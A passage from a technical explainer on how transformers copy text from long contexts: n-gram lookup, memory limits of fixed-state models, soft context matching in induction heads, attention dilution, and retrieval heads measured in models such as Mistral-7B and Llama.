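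For a string of 1,000 letters from a 26-letter alphabet, the bound on the probability of a repeated n-gram is 0.08 for $n=5$ and 0.003 for $n=6$. Each additional letter lowers the bound by a factor of 26, so the n-grams can be short.

### How many tokens trained models match

The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but training might not produce them. To test this, Jelassi and colleagues trained transformers of about 160 million parameters to copy strings of random letters. The best one used the same window-limited heads as the proof. After training on strings of at most 50 letters, it copied strings of 1,000 letters almost perfectly.

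They then tested such a model on strings in which they had overwritten one $n$-gram with a copy of another, usually leaving a different letter after it. A model that matches more than $n$ letters can still tell the two places apart. Accuracy stayed about the same for duplicates of up to four letters and began to fall at five. The model's accuracy on ordinary random strings was also close to that of a perfect five-letter lookup. Both results suggest that it matched about five letters, or 16.3 nats.

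The five-letter match length may partly reflect the design of the model and the task. Jelassi and colleagues tried between two and ten window-limited heads and found that six worked best, which gives later layers easy access to the last six letters. The strings were also short. At 300 letters, a length they used in another experiment, the bound on repeats is 0.2 for four-letter matches and 0.008 for five-letter ones, so there is little to gain from a longer match. There is no reason to expect the same number in a language model that works with a larger vocabulary and far less uniform text.

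Lindqvist and Orvieto measured the surprisal of rare tokens in natural text, using a transformer of about 340 million parameters. Surprisal averaged 5.79 nats at a token's first mention. When the token returned within 511 tokens, its surprisal averaged 4.03 nats if the preceding token was different and 1.79 nats if it was the same as before. One matching preceding token was associated with a drop of 2.2 nats. The match may not account for the whole drop, because words that keep the same neighbour, such as the second half of a name, are probably easier to predict anyway.

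Lindqvist and Orvieto tested this more directly. They took trivia questions with supporting documents and replaced each answer in the document with random words, so that knowledge from training would not help. After the document they put either the usual prompt, which restated the question with the answer missing, or only the four words that came just before the answer. They used only documents in which those four words occurred once. The transformer produced the replacement in 16.4 percent of cases with the usual prompt and 73.8 percent with the four words. With the original answers left in the document, the four words gave 83.6 percent, so some of the remaining failures probably occurred because the replacements were odd. Four words are therefore usually enough for a small model to find a place in a document of a few hundred tokens, if they come just before that place and occur nowhere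 else in the document.

### A short address and a large store

The threshold of 13.8 nats for a million tokens is about 20 bits, just enough to number a million positions. So little information is needed because the matching tokens only have to identify one position. The model also needs the text at that position, and until it has seen the matching tokens, it could need any part of the context.

Jelassi and colleagues tested whether models could find an n-gram in a string and output the tokens that followed it. When the n-gram came after the string, transformers trained on strings of up to 30 letters lost only a little accuracy at 100. Fixed-state models, which compress everything they have read into a memory of constant size, did poorly beyond their training lengths. But they generalised perfectly to longer strings when the n-gram came first, because they could check for it as they read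 and discard the rest.

For copying, Jelassi and colleagues proved a lower bound on the memory a fixed-state model needs. Once the model has read the string, everything it outputs depends on the state of its memory. A memory of $b$ bits has $2^b$ possible states and so can lead to at most $2^b$ different outputs. There are $D^L$ possible strings, so on random strings

$$\text{error rate}\ge 1-\frac{2^b}{D^L}$$

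If the memory is smaller than $L\log_2D-1$ bits, the model gets more than half of the strings wrong. This holds no matter how many parameters the model has or how it updates its memory. An ordinary transformer avoids the limit because its KV cache grows with the text.

For 20,000 random tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, the bound is about 37 kilobytes. English is more predictable, so an ideal code would need less than 9 kilobytes at 2.4 nats per token, which is close to the average surprisal in Lindqvist and Orvieto's transformer. Mistral 7B's KV cache for the same number of tokens takes 2.4 GiB, about 70,000 times the bound for random tokens. The bound includes only the bits needed to identify the text, whereas the cache stores the text in a form that attention can search directly.

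Discarding part of the store is risky even when that part looks useless. A million tokens of Mistral-7B's keys and values take up 128.5 GiB, and Oskin tried to reduce this by dropping unused passages. The model found a planted code in all 16 test documents with the full store, in 8 with room for 512,000 tokens, and in 5 with room for 256,000. None of the dropped passages had been used before, so past use did not predict which passages the question would require.

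Jelassi and colleagues found a similar weakness in trained language models. They compared Pythia, a family of transformers, with Mamba, a family of fixed-state models, both trained on the Pile. In a copying test, each prompt contained a piece of web text twice, followed by its first word, and the model had to write the text out a third time. The smallest Pythia, with 410 million parameters, did far better than the largest Mamba, with 2.8 billion. When they shuffled the words, which makes text harder to compress, the largest Mamba failed on every string of 300 tokens. The smallest Pythia was also better than the largest Mamba at looking up numbers in phone books with 70 or more entries. Yet at equal size, the Mamba models were generally slightly better at predicting ordinary text.

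The lower bound does not fully explain these failures. Jelassi and colleagues point out that a state of 1,000 32-bit numbers could in principle hold 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. The larger Mamba models had room for the text they failed to copy, so something other than memory size must have limited them.

### What a fixed state can learn to hold

Lindqvist and Orvieto examined that gap with linear attention, a family of fixed-state models that replaces the growing cache with a matrix. In the simplest version, each new token adds the product of its key and value to the matrix. Multiplying the matrix by a query then returns a mixture of all the stored values, each weighted by how well its key matches. Since there is no softmax to sharpen the weights, keys that partly match interfere with the right one. DeltaNet, one member of the family, reduces this interference by partly erasing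 what the matrix already returns for a key before it writes the new value:

$$H_t=\left(I-\beta_t k_tk_t^{\top}\right)H_{t-1}+\beta_t k_tv_t^{\top}$$

Here $H_t$ is the matrix after token $t$, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\beta_t$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old content the update replaces.

In tests with small networks trained only for recall, capacity grew in proportion to the size of the state matrix. The networks retrieved about one key-value pair for every 32 numbers in the state, almost regardless of how many parameters they had. When copying random tokens, they managed about one token for every 30 numbers. Even at 16 bits per number, this is about 500 bits per token. The lower bound is 12 bits per token for the copying test's vocabulary of 4,096.

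The ratio held at larger sizes. A single DeltaNet layer with 131,072 numbers in its state, the size Lindqvist and Orvieto used in their language models, correctly predicted 3,701 of 4,096 random tokens. The state consists of eight 128 by 128 matrices, each holding as many numbers as the keys and values of 64 tokens in an ordinary attention head with 128 dimensions. A fixed state can therefore store text more compactly than a KV cache.

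Language models with the same kind of layer made little use of this capacity. Lindqvist and Orvieto trained a DeltaNet model and a softmax transformer on 15 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, with contexts of 4,096 tokens. They then gave each model a passage twice in a row and measured how often it correctly predicted the next token of the second copy. The model always received the correct preceding tokens, so a wrong prediction could not affect later ones. Without the first copy, it still predicted about half of the tokens correctly.

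With a passage of 2,048 tokens, the softmax model predicted 95.4 percent of the second copy and DeltaNet predicted 56 percent. At 4,096 tokens, DeltaNet fell to about 50 percent, no better than it did without the first copy. The softmax model fell to 33 percent because the two copies totaled 8,192 tokens, twice the length it had trained on.

After further training on the copying task, with passages of 1,024 to 4,096 tokens, DeltaNet reached 99.8 percent at 4,096 tokens with the same state size as before, and the softmax model copied perfectly at every tested length up to 4,096. At 8,192 tokens, the softmax model fell to 3 percent, although its cache still held every token of the passage. DeltaNet declined gradually, to 62 percent at 16,384. After a second round of training with passages of up to 16,384 tokens, DeltaNet reached 98 percent at that length and 77 percent at 32,768.

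The softmax model collapsed because it failed to find text that it had stored. It used rotary position encoding, which Jelassi and colleagues had found did much worse than two alternatives on strings longer than those in training. One alternative lowers attention scores steadily with distance, and the other supplies no explicit position. Training on longer passages might have helped the softmax model too, but Lindqvist and Orvieto reported this second round of training only for DeltaNet.

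Copy training lowered DeltaNet's accuracy on passages it had not seen before from 49.4 to 22.4 percent, so the experiment shows what the state can hold rather than how to build a better language model. A milder approach repeated some sentences within ordinary training text and gave extra weight to tokens that distant context helps to predict. Applied during the last fifth of training, this brought DeltaNet and three other linear-attention models level with the normally trained softmax model on rare pairs repeated from at least 512 tokens back, but made their predictions of ordinary text slightly worse. Repeated rare pairs make up only 1.7 percent of the tokens in FineWeb-Edu, so normal training probably does too little to teach a fixed-state model this kind of recall.

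## How attention weighs partial and gapped matches

The n-gram lookup of Jelassi and colleagues copies a token only from a place where all of the last $n$ tokens match. It is this strict because a large constant multiplies every score before the softmax. With a smaller constant, places where only some of the tokens match also receive attention. The lookup is then less exact, but it can find a passage whose wording has changed slightly, such as the pump clause in a letter that has "vendor" instead of "supplier".

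In *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026) worked out what an induction circuit computes in this case, which they call soft context matching. The circuit scores every earlier position by which of its preceding tokens match the current context, then predicts from all of these positions, giving more weight to those with higher scores.

### Scoring each earlier position

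The circuit has two layers and compares $k$ tokens. The first layer has $k$ heads, one for each distance from one to $k$ tokens back. Each head copies the token at that distance into a separate part of the residual stream. The vector at each position then encodes its own token and the $k$ tokens before it, in order.

The second layer has a single head. At the current position $t$, its query encodes the latest $k$ tokens. At an earlier position $s$, the key encodes the $k$ tokens just before $s$, and the value encodes the token at $s$, which is the candidate to copy. D'Angelo and colleagues define the match mask as the set of places where the two lists agree:

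$$M_s=\{\,r\in\{1,\dots,k\}: x_{t-r+1}=x_{s-r}\,\}$$

The number $r$ is the lag. Lag 1 compares the latest token with the one just before $s$, and lag 2 compares the tokens before those. The mask can contain any combination of lags, so a match at lag 3 counts even if lag 2 does not match. Each lag has its own learned strength $\beta_r$. The head adds up the strengths of the matching lags, and the softmax exponentiates the sum, so position $s$ gets the weight

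$$w_s=\exp\Big(\sum_{r\in M_s}\beta_r\Big)$$

The probability of token $m$ is then the share of the weight on positions that hold $m$:

$$P(m)=\frac{e^{\kappa}/|V|+\sum_{s:\,x_s=m}w_s}{e^{\kappa}+\sum_s w_s}$$

Here $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary, and $\kappa$ is the score of a special token at the start of the text. Without that token, the two terms with $e^\kappa$ drop out.

Suppose that $k=3$ and $\beta=(2,1,1)$, values chosen only for illustration. The letter so far ends in "the vendor shall", and the head compares these words with four places in the contract file:

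| Preceding words | Candidate | Matching lags | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the vendor shall | invoice | 1, 2, 3 | 4 | 55 |
| the supplier shall | indemnify | 1, 3 | 3 | 20 |
| each party shall | keep | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| copies of the | manual | none | 0 | 1 |

A lookup that required the last two words to match would miss the pump clause. Here the clause gets a weight of 20, because the mismatch at lag 2 only divides the full weight by $e^1$, or 2.7. The full match still gets more weight, 55, although it is the wrong passage to quote. If three copies of the clause had "supplier", their combined weight of 60 would exceed that.

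### From exact counting to smoothing

If the strengths are very large, almost all the weight goes to the positions with the best match, so when the full context has occurred before, the circuit counts what followed it. If the strengths are zero, every position has the same weight and the circuit predicts each word in proportion to its frequency in the context. Strengths in between mix these predictions.

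Designers of older statistical language models faced the same choice, because long contexts are informative but rarely recur. D'Angelo and colleagues show that with equal strengths $\beta$ and no special token, the prediction can be rewritten as

$$P(m)=\frac{\sum_M\gamma^{|M|}K_M(m)}{\sum_M\gamma^{|M|}K_M},\qquad \gamma=e^{\beta}-1$$

where $M$ runs over all $2^k$ sets of lags and $|M|$ is the number of lags in the set. $K_M$ counts the earlier positions that match at least on the lags in $M$, and $K_M(m)$ counts those that also hold token $m$. The circuit therefore mixes the predictions of every pattern, with and without gaps. Jelinek–Mercer smoothing, a method from 1980, also mixes contexts of different lengths, but uses only unbroken runs that end at the latest token, with weights fixed in advance. In the transformer, the weights depend on how often each pattern occurs in the text. When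 no full match exists, shorter and gapped patterns take over without any separate rule.

The special token, usually called the beginning-of-sequence token, provides another kind of smoothing. In the construction, its vector contains an equal amount of every vocabulary token, so its score is the same for every query. It adds $e^\kappa/|V|$ to the weight of each possible next token, as if each had already followed the current context some number of times. Statisticians call these additions pseudo-counts. If the vocabulary has five tokens, each with a pseudo-count of one, and only full matches count, then after a single match the probability of its successor is $(1+1)/(1+5)$, or one third, instead of the 100 percent it would be without pseudo-counts. The attention sinks described earlier add almost nothing to the output, but this token adds a uniform distribution, which keeps the model's predictions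 closer to uniform when there are few matches.

### How closely trained models follow the formula

D'Angelo and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on artificial sequences built from five tokens. Each token's probabilities depended on the two tokens before it, and every sequence had its own random rules, which the model had to infer from that sequence. In one version, the 25 possible pairs of preceding tokens had unrelated rules. In the other, pairs ending in the same token had similar rules, so partial matches were informative.

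With unrelated rules and no beginning-of-sequence token, a hand-built circuit that counted only exact matches predicted poorly on short sequences, where few pairs recur. The trained transformers and a hand-built circuit with softer matching both came close to the best possible predictions. Adding the beginning-of-sequence token brought the exact-match circuit close to the optimum too. With related rules, a hand-built circuit with only two trainable numbers, $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, did about as well as the fully trained transformers. The circuit and the transformers all beat smoothing with any fixed pseudo-count that the researchers tried.

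The attention patterns also followed the construction. First-layer heads attended to the tokens one and two positions back, and the second-layer head put weight on both full and partial matches when the rules were related. A standard transformer with feed-forward layers showed the same pattern. The models learned a larger strength for lag 1 than for lag 2, which makes sense for this task because pairs with the same latest token had similar rules.

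The best strength also depends on the length of the text. For the task with unrelated rules, an approximate formula from D'Angelo and colleagues gives a $\beta$ of about 2.0 for 64 tokens and 4.4 for 1,024. Longer sequences contain more full matches, so partial ones become less useful.

These experiments used small models and artificial data. At least some of the runs without the beginning-of-sequence token started with copying heads already in the first layer, so those runs mainly test the second layer. The task also treats all tokens alike. D'Angelo and colleagues prove that if the initial weights also treat all tokens alike, training can produce only comparisons that check whether two tokens are identical. Tokens in natural language are not interchangeable in this way, so a head in a real model might treat "vendor" as a partial match for "supplier".

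### Why a longer text needs higher scores

The table above compared only a few candidates. In a document of 10,000 tokens, almost every position might fail to match at any lag, but each would still have a weight of 1. The full match, with its weight of 55, would then get about 0.5 percent of the attention. To get 90 percent, it would need a weight of 90,000 and therefore a score of $\ln 90{,}000$, or 11.4. In general, to get a share $a$ of the attention against $L$ positions that score zero, it needs

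$$\text{score}=\ln L+\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$$

For a share of 90 percent, this is $\ln L$ plus 2.2, or 12.1 for the 20,000-token contract and 16.0 for a million tokens. These figures are calculated from the formula, not measured in a model.

The summed surprisal of the matching tokens must also exceed $\ln L$, but for a different reason: high surprisal makes chance matches unlikely, while high scores reduce the attention that goes to positions that do not match. If the token at lag $r$ has frequency $p_r$ and tokens occur independently, the two conditions combine into a rough estimate of the share that goes to one full match:

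$$\text{share}\approx\frac{1}{1+L\prod_{r=1}^{k}\left(p_r+(1-p_r)e^{-\beta_r}\right)}$$

Each factor in the product is at least as large as both $p_r$ and $e^{-\beta_r}$. A lag therefore contributes no more selectivity than the smaller of its strength $\beta_r$ and its token's surprisal. For example, suppose we raise the strengths to $(5.7, 2.85, 2.85)$, which add up to 11.4. In 10,000 tokens, a full match on three tokens of 10 nats each then gets about 90 percent of the attention, as before. A full match on three common tokens of 4 nats each gets only about 45 percent, because many other positions match one or two of them and now have large weights. With these common tokens, the strengths have to rise to about $(10, 5, 5)$ before the full match gets 90 percent.

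A trained model can't raise its scores without limit, so its attention tends to spread out as the text grows, which researchers call dilution. One remedy is to multiply all scores by a factor that grows with the length $n$ of the text. *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simplified case in which one token scores 1 and all others score $\rho$. If the model multiplies the scores by $\gamma\ln n$, where $\gamma$ is now a constant, the token that scores 1 has a weight of $n^\gamma$ and the others together have about $n^{1+\gamma\rho}$. In a long text, that token outweighs the others only if $\gamma(1-\rho)>1$, which means that its lead after scaling must exceed $\ln n$.

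In their model, each token scores itself highest, so too large a factor is also harmful because each token then attends only to itself. Chen and colleagues list several methods that use a factor proportional to $\ln n$, including the one in Qwen models, while YaRN uses $(\ln n)^2$. Hayase and Karakida (2026) proved in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* that the right factor depends on how many other positions score close to the best one. This explains why earlier analyses had arrived at different rules, from $\sqrt{\ln n}$ to $(\ln n)^2$.

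Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures*, used the entropy of attention to measure dilution in 345-million-parameter models trained on contexts of about 8,000 tokens. Entropy is $\ln n$ nats when attention is spread evenly over $n$ tokens and lower when it is concentrated, so doubling the text adds 0.69 nats if attention is perfectly even. In a model with full attention, entropy changed by 0.71 nats on average when the text doubled to 16,000 tokens, and by 2.64 nats at 64,000 tokens. Multiplying the queries by a factor that grew with the logarithm of the length roughly halved these changes, to 0.36 and 1.31 nats, and partly restored the model's ability to find planted facts.

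Attention can be concentrated on the wrong text. Hu and colleagues also compared two designs that first select a fixed number of blocks and then attend within them. Entropy changed little in either, by 0.31 nats in one and 0.20 in the other at 64,000 tokens. But at 32,000 tokens, the first design correctly answered only 25 percent of questions about a single planted fact, while the second correctly answered all of them. As the text grew, the first design ranked the block containing the answer at the top much less often.

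Some results favour finer adjustments to the scores. In *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* (2026), multiplying all scores by 1.5 improved recall of planted facts in long texts, but a factor that grew with the logarithm of each token's position improved it more. *AdaRoPE* (2026) argues that different heads need different scaling. This is plausible in an induction circuit, where a head that searches the whole context would need its scores scaled for text length more than a head that always attends to the previous token.

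### Longer matches get more attention in Mistral-7B

Oskin examined whether longer matches also receive more attention when a large model reads ordinary prose. Mistral-7B read 100 extracts of 2,048 tokens each from four novels. For every earlier position, Oskin counted how many consecutive tokens just before it matched the latest tokens in the text. To measure how much the match mattered, Oskin divided the head's attention on that position by its average attention at the same distance, leaving out attention sinks. A ratio of 1 means the head had no preference for the position.

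| Heads | One matching token | Two | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,024 heads, weighted by attention | 1.7 | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| Layer 18, head 0 | 20.7 | 176.3 | 147.0 |
| Layer 20, head 6 | 7.0 | 52.3 | 66.7 |
| Layer 22, head 29 | 3.2 | 7.8 | 8.9 |

Most heads that attended strongly to matches followed this trend. Of the 107 heads that gave single-token matches at least three times the average attention, 101 gave longer matches at least 1.5 times as much again. The effect was strongest in a few specialised heads. In head 0 of layer 18, about half of all attention outside the sinks went to positions that followed a match.

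On a logarithmic scale, the scale of the scores, the average for all heads rose by 0.80 for the second matching token and by only 0.19 for any further ones. Equal strengths at every lag would produce equal steps. The smaller last step may mean that older tokens have lower strengths, as they did in D'Angelo and colleagues' small models. But heads that already give most of their attention to a match also can't give it much more. Averages over many heads can't separate these explanations.

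The measurements also do not test gapped matches, because Oskin stopped counting at the first mismatch. "The supplier shall" and "the vendor shall" therefore counted as a one-token match, even though "the" also matches at lag 3. The study did not disable any heads to test whether they caused the model's predictions, and some of the heads also attend to earlier occurrences whose preceding tokens do not match. Still, the results are good evidence that induction in a large model uses more than the current token.

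### Learning from the context which tokens matter

In soft context matching, training fixes the strength of each lag, but the most informative tokens may differ from one text to another. An earlier paper, *Unveiling Induction Heads* (2024) by Chen, Sheen and colleagues, described a generalised induction head that compares only an informative subset of the preceding tokens, and proved that an idealised form of training finds it. Later work studied models that must infer from each text which tokens are informative.

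In *Selective Induction Heads*, D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion (2025) trained transformers on sequences in which each token depended on a single earlier token. That token was one, two or three places back, depending on the sequence. The probabilities linking the two tokens were the same in every sequence, so the model could learn them in training and had to infer only the lag.

They constructed a three-layer circuit that solves this task:

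1. The first layer checks how well each lag explains each token. Suppose that a token would have had probability 0.1 if it depended on the previous token, 0.6 if it depended on the one two places back and 0.3 for three places back. The lags then score 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3.
2. The second layer averages each lag's scores over the whole sequence.
3. The third layer attends to the token at the lag with the highest average, and the output layer turns that token into a prediction.

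Trained three-layer transformers predicted about as well as a statistical method that picks the most likely lag, and their attention patterns in the first and third layers were nearly identical to those in the construction. Two-layer models failed with every combination of heads that D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion tried, and models with more than three layers did no better than three-layer ones. This circuit attends to a recent token at a distance inferred from the rest of the sequence, whereas an ordinary induction head searches for an earlier copy of the current token.

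Text can depend on more than one lag. In *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (2026), D'Angelo and Flammarion studied sequences in which several earlier tokens influence the next one by unknown amounts. They showed that a three-layer transformer can estimate these amounts from the context with one step of mirror descent, a standard optimisation method. Transformers they trained from scratch learned similar solutions, and deeper models did about as well as several steps of mirror descent.

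Large language models also contain heads that adapt to the context. Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025, *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*) tested three Qwen2.5 models on sequences built from eight random tokens. They arranged the tokens in four orders, repeated each order eight times, and shuffled the blocks. Since the same token could have a different successor in each order, matching the current token alone was not enough to predict the next one. All three models learned to predict these sequences. Some induction heads in later layers came to attend to successors from blocks with the right order, while those in earlier layers kept attending to successors from any block.

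Removing all induction heads reduced the accuracy of the two smaller models to chance and severely reduced that of the largest, a three-billion-parameter model. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, Saanum and colleagues then removed one head that attended to the previous token. An induction head in the next layer still attended to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current one, but it lost almost all preference for the right blocks. The earlier head evidently supplied more than the identity of the previous token. Several heads that each attend one token back can carry information further across successive layers, so a large model may not need a separate head for every lag.

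Induction heads in the same layer can attend to different copies of a repeated passage. In *Not all induction heads are created equal*, Saanum and Schulz (2025) repeated a phrase from Shakespeare seven times in one prompt to the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. One head in layer 15 attended mainly to the latest copy, another to the first, and a third to all copies about equally. The formula for soft context matching predicts equal attention when the copies match equally well, so the first two heads must also use position. When Saanum and Schulz scrambled the words of the third copy, two of the heads almost stopped attending to it. Comparing several tokens would have this effect, because most words in the scrambled copy no longer follow the same words.

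Induction can depend on context outside the few preceding tokens. Saanum and colleagues gave the model a text about visiting the Alamo in San Antonio and the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco, which ended "After seeing the Alamo, I realized how much I liked San". A head in layer 19 attended more to "Antonio" than to "Francisco", while one in layer 2 attended to both about equally. Average results over 32 prompts of this kind were similar. An unbroken match could not have favoured either city, because the word just before the final "San" differs from the words before both earlier ones. A gapped match could have favoured "Antonio", since "I" stands two places before "San" in both "I visited San" and "I liked San". But several of the other prompts offer no such match. One introduces two cousins, David Chen and David Lee, identifies the one to call only by saying that his surname has three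 letters, and ends with "so I called David". None of the three words before the last "David" matches the word in the same position before either earlier "David". The average result therefore suggests that these heads also use clues from outside the last few words.

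## Which attention heads do the long-range copying

Only a small fraction of a large model's attention heads copy text from far back in the context. Researchers find these heads by recording where each head attends while the model copies, and test a head's role by disabling it.

### Detecting retrieval heads

Wu, Wang and colleagues introduced the name "retrieval head" in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2025, first released in 2024). They used the needle-in-a-haystack test, which hides one sentence (the needle) in a long, unrelated text (the haystack) and asks the model a question about the needle. One needle was about eating a sandwich in Dolores Park in San Francisco on a sunny day.

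While the model writes its answer, a head scores a hit on a token if it meets two conditions. The position that receives most of its attention must lie inside the needle, and the token there must be the one the model is writing. If the pump clause were the needle and the model were about to write "against", a head would score only if it attended most strongly to "against" in the original clause. The retrieval score is the share of the needle that the head copies in this way:

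$$\text{retrieval score}=\frac{\text{needle tokens on which the head scores a hit}}{\text{tokens in the needle}}$$

Wu and colleagues averaged this score over about 600 tests per model, using three needles, texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and ten positions in each text. They counted a head as a retrieval head if its average exceeded 0.1. Across models from four families, mostly with 6 to 34 billion parameters, about 3 to 6 percent of heads qualified, and fewer than 1 percent scored above 0.5. Between 45 and 73 percent of heads never scored above zero.

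Further training barely changed which heads these were. The retrieval scores of Llama 2 7B, which reads 4,000 tokens, had a correlation of 0.84 with those of a version trained further to read 80,000. The heads of a Qwen model were similarly stable after chat training. Copying from 50,000 tokens away therefore seems to reuse heads that formed on much shorter texts.

### What happens without them

Disabling the top 20 retrieval heads in the Llama 2 model with an 80,000-token context lowered its needle-in-a-haystack score to 63.6 out of 100, compared with 94.7 when 20 random heads were disabled. In every model that Wu and colleagues tested this way, disabling 50 retrieval heads lowered the score to below 50.

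The errors changed as more heads were removed. At first the model left out part of the needle, such as the sandwich, because the remaining heads copied only some of the tokens. Later it invented fluent but wrong answers, such as going to the beach. When it did this, the retrieval heads attended mostly to the first tokens of the input, which act as attention sinks. The model also gave wrong answers with all heads intact, when the retrieval heads attended to the wrong sentence.

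Retrieval heads also matter for more ordinary questions. Wu and colleagues had Mistral-7B-Instruct answer questions about paragraphs from recent news articles, which it could not have memorised. Disabling 50 retrieval heads lowered the answers' word overlap with the correct answers by 9.2 points on a 100-point scale, and disabling 100 lowered it by 23.1 points. Disabling random heads made no significant difference. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, answered without written reasoning, disabling 100 retrieval heads lowered accuracy only from 57 to 54 percent, about the same as disabling random heads.

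Results on mathematical word problems are harder to interpret because removing a tenth of a model's heads does general damage. When the model wrote out its reasoning, removing the top 100 retrieval heads cut accuracy from 45.1 to 2.0 percent, but removing 100 random heads also cut it to 21.3 percent. The fairest measure of what retrieval heads contribute is the gap between those two reduced accuracies.

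### Are they induction heads?

*Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) distinguishes induction heads from retrieval heads by how they are defined. An induction head responds to a repeated token and predicts the token that followed it earlier. Researchers identify a retrieval head by its attention to a known target that answers a question.

In practice the definitions overlap. Once the model has written "Dolores", an ordinary induction head attends to "Park" in the needle, which counts toward its retrieval score. The definitions can differ at the start of an answer, where the next word need not follow any token the model has just read or written.

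*HeadMem* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the overlap between heads that attend from a question to its answer and heads that track repeated text. It processed the question separately from the document, then ranked heads by how much attention the question's tokens put on the answer. QRHead, as *DySCO* (2026) describes it, also looks at attention from the question to the context rather than measuring copying. Ma and colleagues kept the top 16 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B and gave the model a sequence of random tokens followed by the same sequence again. These heads put an average of 19.5 percent of their attention on the correct successor, the token that came next in the first copy, compared with 2.3 percent for the other heads.

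They found a similar pattern with real questions. When a question token had appeared in the document, the Llama heads put 9.0 percent of that token's attention just after the earlier occurrence, compared with 0.4 percent for other heads. Mistral's heads did the same, but Qwen2.5's attended to the matching token itself. Wu and colleagues' rule would usually not count that as a hit, because the matching token is not normally the one the model is about to write. Retrieval heads in Llama and Mistral therefore behave largely like induction heads, while those in Qwen2.5 also match tokens but attend to a different position.

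Disabling the 16 heads lowered Llama's score on questions about 32,000-token documents from 82.5 to 54.4. As a control, Ma and colleagues disabled 23 random sets of 16 heads from the same layers, and the median score was 79.3. This control is stronger than choosing random heads from the whole model because it rules out the possibility that disabling any 16 heads in those layers would lower the score as much.

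### The active heads change with each token

A fixed list of retrieval heads comes from averaging over many tests. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, applied the rule for scoring a hit to each generated token separately. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 13 heads scored a hit on a typical token, but the number varied widely, and 238 of the 1,024 heads scored at least once. The set also changed quickly. The overlap between consecutive tokens (heads active on both divided by heads active on either) was 0.28, or about six shared heads for two sets of 13.

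To test whether each token needed its own heads, Lin and colleagues ran every step twice, first to identify the active heads and then to generate the token again with those heads disabled. This harmed retrieval far more than disabling the same average number of heads from the top of the fixed ranking. When they disabled the active heads progressively, accuracy fell from 100 percent to zero by the time 20 were disabled. Some heads from the top of the fixed ranking became active in their place, but this did not restore the answers.

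This comparison favours the changing set, because the researchers select its heads after seeing which token the model will write. The paper's overlap figures also suggest a more stable system than its title does, because nearly all of the active heads came from the top 100 of the fixed ranking, the same tenth of the model's heads. Lin and colleagues report an average overlap of 0.1236 between the active heads and this top 100. The two sets together contain at least 100 heads, so on average at least 12.4 heads belonged to both, out of an average of 13.0 active heads. Lin and colleagues instead take the low overlap as evidence that a larger fixed list would still miss most of the active heads.

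### Where attention goes in ordinary prose

Needle tests show what heads do when the model has something to retrieve. Oskin classified the attention of all 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B by the position it fell on as the model read the extracts from four novels. About 60 percent of the attention went to attention sinks, and the table breaks down the rest.

| What the heads attended to | Share of attention outside the sinks |
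|---|---|
| The current token itself | 7.2% |
| The previous token | 8.1% |
| Tokens 2 to 8 back | 18.1% |
| Tokens 9 to 64 back | 19.1% |
| Content words 65 or more tokens back | 18.4% |
| Function words and punctuation 65 or more tokens back | 17.3% |
| The token after an earlier match (induction) | 3.4% |
| An earlier occurrence of the current token, or the token before it | 2.5% |
| Sentence starts, numbers, quotation marks and brackets | 5.8% |

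About half of this attention stayed within 64 tokens, and induction accounted for very little of it. A few heads, such as head 0 of layer 18, specialise in copying, which an average over all heads doesn't show. Most heads mix several operations, and for the median head, the most common operation accounted for only 23 percent of its attention outside the sinks.

The figure for the sinks depends on Oskin's broad definition, which includes the special token at the start, the first 64 positions of each extract, all newlines, and any other token that attracted more than 5 percent of the extract's attention. Sinks received 84 percent of attention in layer 2 but only 35 to 39 percent in layers 0 and 13. A quarter of the heads put at least nine tenths of their attention on sinks for more than 22.6 percent of tokens, so they drew almost no information from the text for those tokens.

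Oskin tested whether the sinks serve a purpose by taking the attention a head gave them and spreading it evenly over the last 64 tokens. In the two layers tested, this harmed the model's predictions more than switching the head off. A head with no useful match apparently does less harm by attending to a sink than by attending to unrelated tokens.

### Reader heads and the choice of an earlier occurrence

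Some of the distant attention helps to predict the next token. Oskin selected 16 heads that read from distant earlier occurrences of the current token, and called them reader heads. Oskin used half of the text to select the heads and the other half for testing, then repeated the procedure with the halves swapped. Thirteen heads, all in layers 15 to 22, were selected both times, and every head selected either time was in layers 12 to 22.

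The test turned the reader heads' attention into a simple rule: find the earlier occurrence of the current token that these heads attend to, and predict the token after it. Oskin added this rule to a fixed predictor that used only the text, and measured how much more often the combination agreed with Mistral-7B's top prediction. The rule applied at 20 percent of positions in one half and 10 percent in the other, and raised agreement by 1.56 and 1.60 percentage points, respectively.

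Copying from the latest occurrence instead gave gains of 0.59 and 0.74 points, and a random occurrence gave 0.30 and 0.49. Oskin tried four rules that were more careful but still used only the text. One chose the occurrence with the longest matching suffix, which is the run of tokens leading up to it that matches the end of the current text. Another used a learned measure of similarity over the previous eight tokens. None of the four gained more than 0.96 points, and adding the reader heads to the best one gained another 0.90 and 0.94.

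The gains are small partly because the fixed predictor had already captured much of the benefit of repetition. The comparison between rules matters more, because every rule copies the token after an occurrence of the same token, and the rules differ only in which occurrence they choose. Attention from the 16 heads contains information about that choice that simple counts and suffix matches miss.

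The longest-suffix rule picked the same occurrence as the heads about half the time. In about a tenth of the cases where the heads' rule applied, the heads were right and the suffix rule was wrong. In these cases, the occurrence the heads chose shared no preceding token with the current text 78 to 80 percent of the time, and it was usually not the most recent one. For instance, at "to pay the", the heads attended to "to tell the" earlier in the same scene, where "coach" came next. At "said the", they attended to "said my convict to the" hundreds of tokens earlier, where "sergeant" came next.

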